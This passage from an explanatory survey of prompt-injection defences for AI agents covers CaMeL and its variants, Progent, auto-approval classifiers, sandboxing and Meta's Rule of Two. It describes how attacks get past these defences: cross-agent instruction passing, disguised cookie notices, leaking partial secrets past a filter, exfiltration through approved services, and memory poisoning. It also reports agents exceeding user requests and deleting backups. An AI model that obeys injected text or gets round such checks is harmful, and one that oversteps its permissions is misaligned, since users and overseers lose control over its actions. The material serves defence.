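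Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any policies, using newer models in their teams of agents. The table gives percentages, and task completion for Claude Fable 5 excludes the tasks it refused.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | With CaMeL | With multi-CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, no defence | With CaMeL | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
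| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CaMeL reduced the number of tasks that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed by about half or more, but reduced it much less for the two strongest models. Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data, a weakness CaMeL shares with other plan-then-execute agents.

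The few attacks that succeeded under CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. An agent put text from a web page into its instructions for a second agent, which treated all of them as trusted. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and outside data through separate channels.

This approach doesn't suit requests like "do whatever Priya's email asks", because nobody can write the plan without reading the email. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on agents with other defences succeeded far more often on such requests than on those that named the action. Users can therefore reduce the risk by saying what they want done.

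### Successors and simpler rules

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail near the end. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before anything runs. In one example, a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT looks for any path through the plan that skips the approval and returns that path to the model, which can then repair the plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

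CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that control a screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the privileged model write every likely branch in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance that frontier models achieve without the restriction. Attackers could also disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice and get the agent to click it. A policy can't easily forbid this, because the action contains only coordinates.

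Progent leaves the agent's loop unchanged and applies fixed rules to the names and arguments of its tool calls. Singh and Srinivasa report that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. In *AutoDojo*, five defences had low attack success rates on the standard attacks, but only Progent's stayed low against the rewritten ones, at least with GPT-4o mini. Progent therefore seems a better choice than CaMeL for many agents, though its protection depends on how well the rules fit the task.

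SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* (2026) says that no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern.

### Asking a person

Many harnesses ask the user to approve risky actions. This works only if the user reads the requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of them (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Most requests were probably harmless, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests they pay more attention to a few important decisions than to many small ones.

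Anthropic also tested whether people pay attention to approval requests. A research company had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and swapped one approval request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, but the decline within sessions is good evidence that frequent requests make people less attentive.

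Users also turn off permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled, and 5% of active command-line users have a rule that allows any shell command.

### Automatic approval

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code users. In this mode, a language-model classifier reviews risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. Actions that only read data run without review. So do edits to files in the user's project, which version control can usually reverse. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands and web requests. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check with written reasoning re-examines whatever the first one flagged.

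The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so instructions in a web page can't reach it directly and the agent can't use its explanations to get an action approved. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system involves the user again.

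The table shows how an early version performed.

| Test | Number of actions | Classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's request | 52 | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

The 17% comes from about nine misses, so the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not approved overwriting the project's history.

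In the study of testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, much more than the testers did, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Agents also work nine times longer between interruptions, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, which is convenient but means an unnoticed mistake can affect more work before anyone looks.

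Trajectory Labs, a third party, tested auto mode against prompt injection in 72 scenarios, running each ten times. With auto mode, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Without it, the average attack success rate was only 0.09%, so the test provides little evidence of how much the classifier adds for those models. OpenAI's comparable review mode made a clearer difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in 5.8% of runs with review and 19.0% with full access and no review.

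### Limiting what an action can reach

Approval can fail, so the agent's account should also have only the permissions the task requires. This is the principle of least privilege, and it extends the advice in "Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents" (CoALA) to keep action spaces small. The calendar assistant, for example, needs permission to read and move events but not to delete them. In *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, NVIDIA's security testers report that the most common failure was a lack of control over who could use an agent. Some agents held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the company's network. The testers recommend giving an agent no more access than the person using it has.

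A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats three limits as mandatory for coding agents:

- They must not connect to arbitrary sites, because this is how stolen data gets out.
- They must not write files outside their working folder.
- They must not change configuration files, because other programs may run commands from these files outside the sandbox.

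Many products leave the sandbox off unless the user turns it on. Sophos, a security company, gives Claude Code and OpenClaw as examples.

Singh and Srinivasa tested how a strict sandbox affects an agent's ordinary work, using a small open model. With network access blocked, no attack did any harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another, because some tasks required an upload. They then let a program outside the sandbox forward requests to an approved service. The uploads worked again, but attackers could add a password to a report going to the same service. A further check blocked any request that contained a complete line from the secret file. Two attacks got around it by sending only part of the line, such as `abc123` instead of `PASSWORD=abc123`.

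A list of approved addresses is not enough if an attacker can choose what the agent sends to them. The EchoLeak attack exploited this weakness by sending data out through an approved Microsoft service. Lists of approved commands can also fail. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher and contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that such lists have made some attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

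Reversible actions limit the harm from mistakes that get past every other check. A calendar tool could keep deleted events for 30 days, and an email tool could wait a minute before sending. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that holds back an action's effects until it has checked them. On AgentDojo, an agent using Qwen3.6-35B completed 87.0% of ordinary tasks without Kairos and 84.6% with it. On more open-ended tasks that contained an attack, completion fell from 55.5% without Kairos to 37.1% with it, mainly because later steps needed effects that the system was still holding back.

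Backups help only if the agent can't delete them too. PocketOS lost a backup that an agent was able to delete. The SANS Institute (a security training organisation) and Amazon's cloud division recommend backups that nobody can alter, kept in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach (Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, 2026).

### The Rule of Two

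Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simple way to decide when an agent needs supervision. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or another reliable check. The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta by counting any change the agent can make, as well as messages that carry data out.

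The office assistant has all three properties, and its developer could remove any one of them. The assistant could read email only from trusted senders, which would rule out most requests from new customers. It could work without access to private data, which would make it useless for managing a calendar. Or it could ask the user before sending a message to a new address or changing an event. The last option keeps most of the assistant's usefulness but depends on the user reading the approval requests.

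Willison, posting as simonw in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may cause damage without access to private data; for example, a web page could get it to post spam. Fogel also notes that researchers have demonstrated attacks on agents with only two properties. Meta says that meeting the rule is not sufficient protection, and that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes.

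The rule also has a gap when an agent has long-term memory, because it applies only to the properties of a single session. An attacker could plant an instruction in the agent's memory while the agent is reading the web without access to private data, and the agent could then read that instruction in a later session that has such access. Developers would have to treat memories from the first session as untrusted input in the second.

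### What security organisations recommend

OWASP ranks prompt injection as the most serious risk to AI applications. According to alokrm's *Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions*, OWASP's guidance distinguishes measures that change what the model reads, such as formatting and screening, from permissions that software enforces when an action runs. alokrm recommends using the reading measures to improve the agent's behaviour and relying on the enforced permissions for authorisation. An approval should also cover one exact action, including its target and content, so that an agent can't get permission for one email and then send another.

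The guidance from SANS and Amazon also calls for software outside the model that denies every tool call unless a rule allows it, and describes this as the most important design for agent security. A person should approve high-impact actions however confident the system is, while low-impact actions can run unattended when confidence is high.

### Can training solve the problem?

Many security researchers think language models will remain vulnerable to prompt injection. Meta calls this a fundamental, unsolved weakness, and Fogel attributes it to models reading instructions and data in a single sequence of tokens. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), as quoted in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, says general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. The paper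 recommends limiting what agents can do.

Others expect training to reduce the risk to a tolerable level. A security blogger commenting on Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still said developers could fix the problem. Falling attack success rates support part of this view, but no test can rule out a low remaining rate, and real attackers can keep trying new wording.

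Whether a low rate of successful attacks is tolerable depends on what the agent can do. One would be a nuisance if the agent could only move meetings, but very costly if it could make large payments. Training may therefore be enough for an agent with few permissions. For agents that can do serious harm, current evidence favours also enforcing limits outside the model, even though these limits reduce how much the agent can do.
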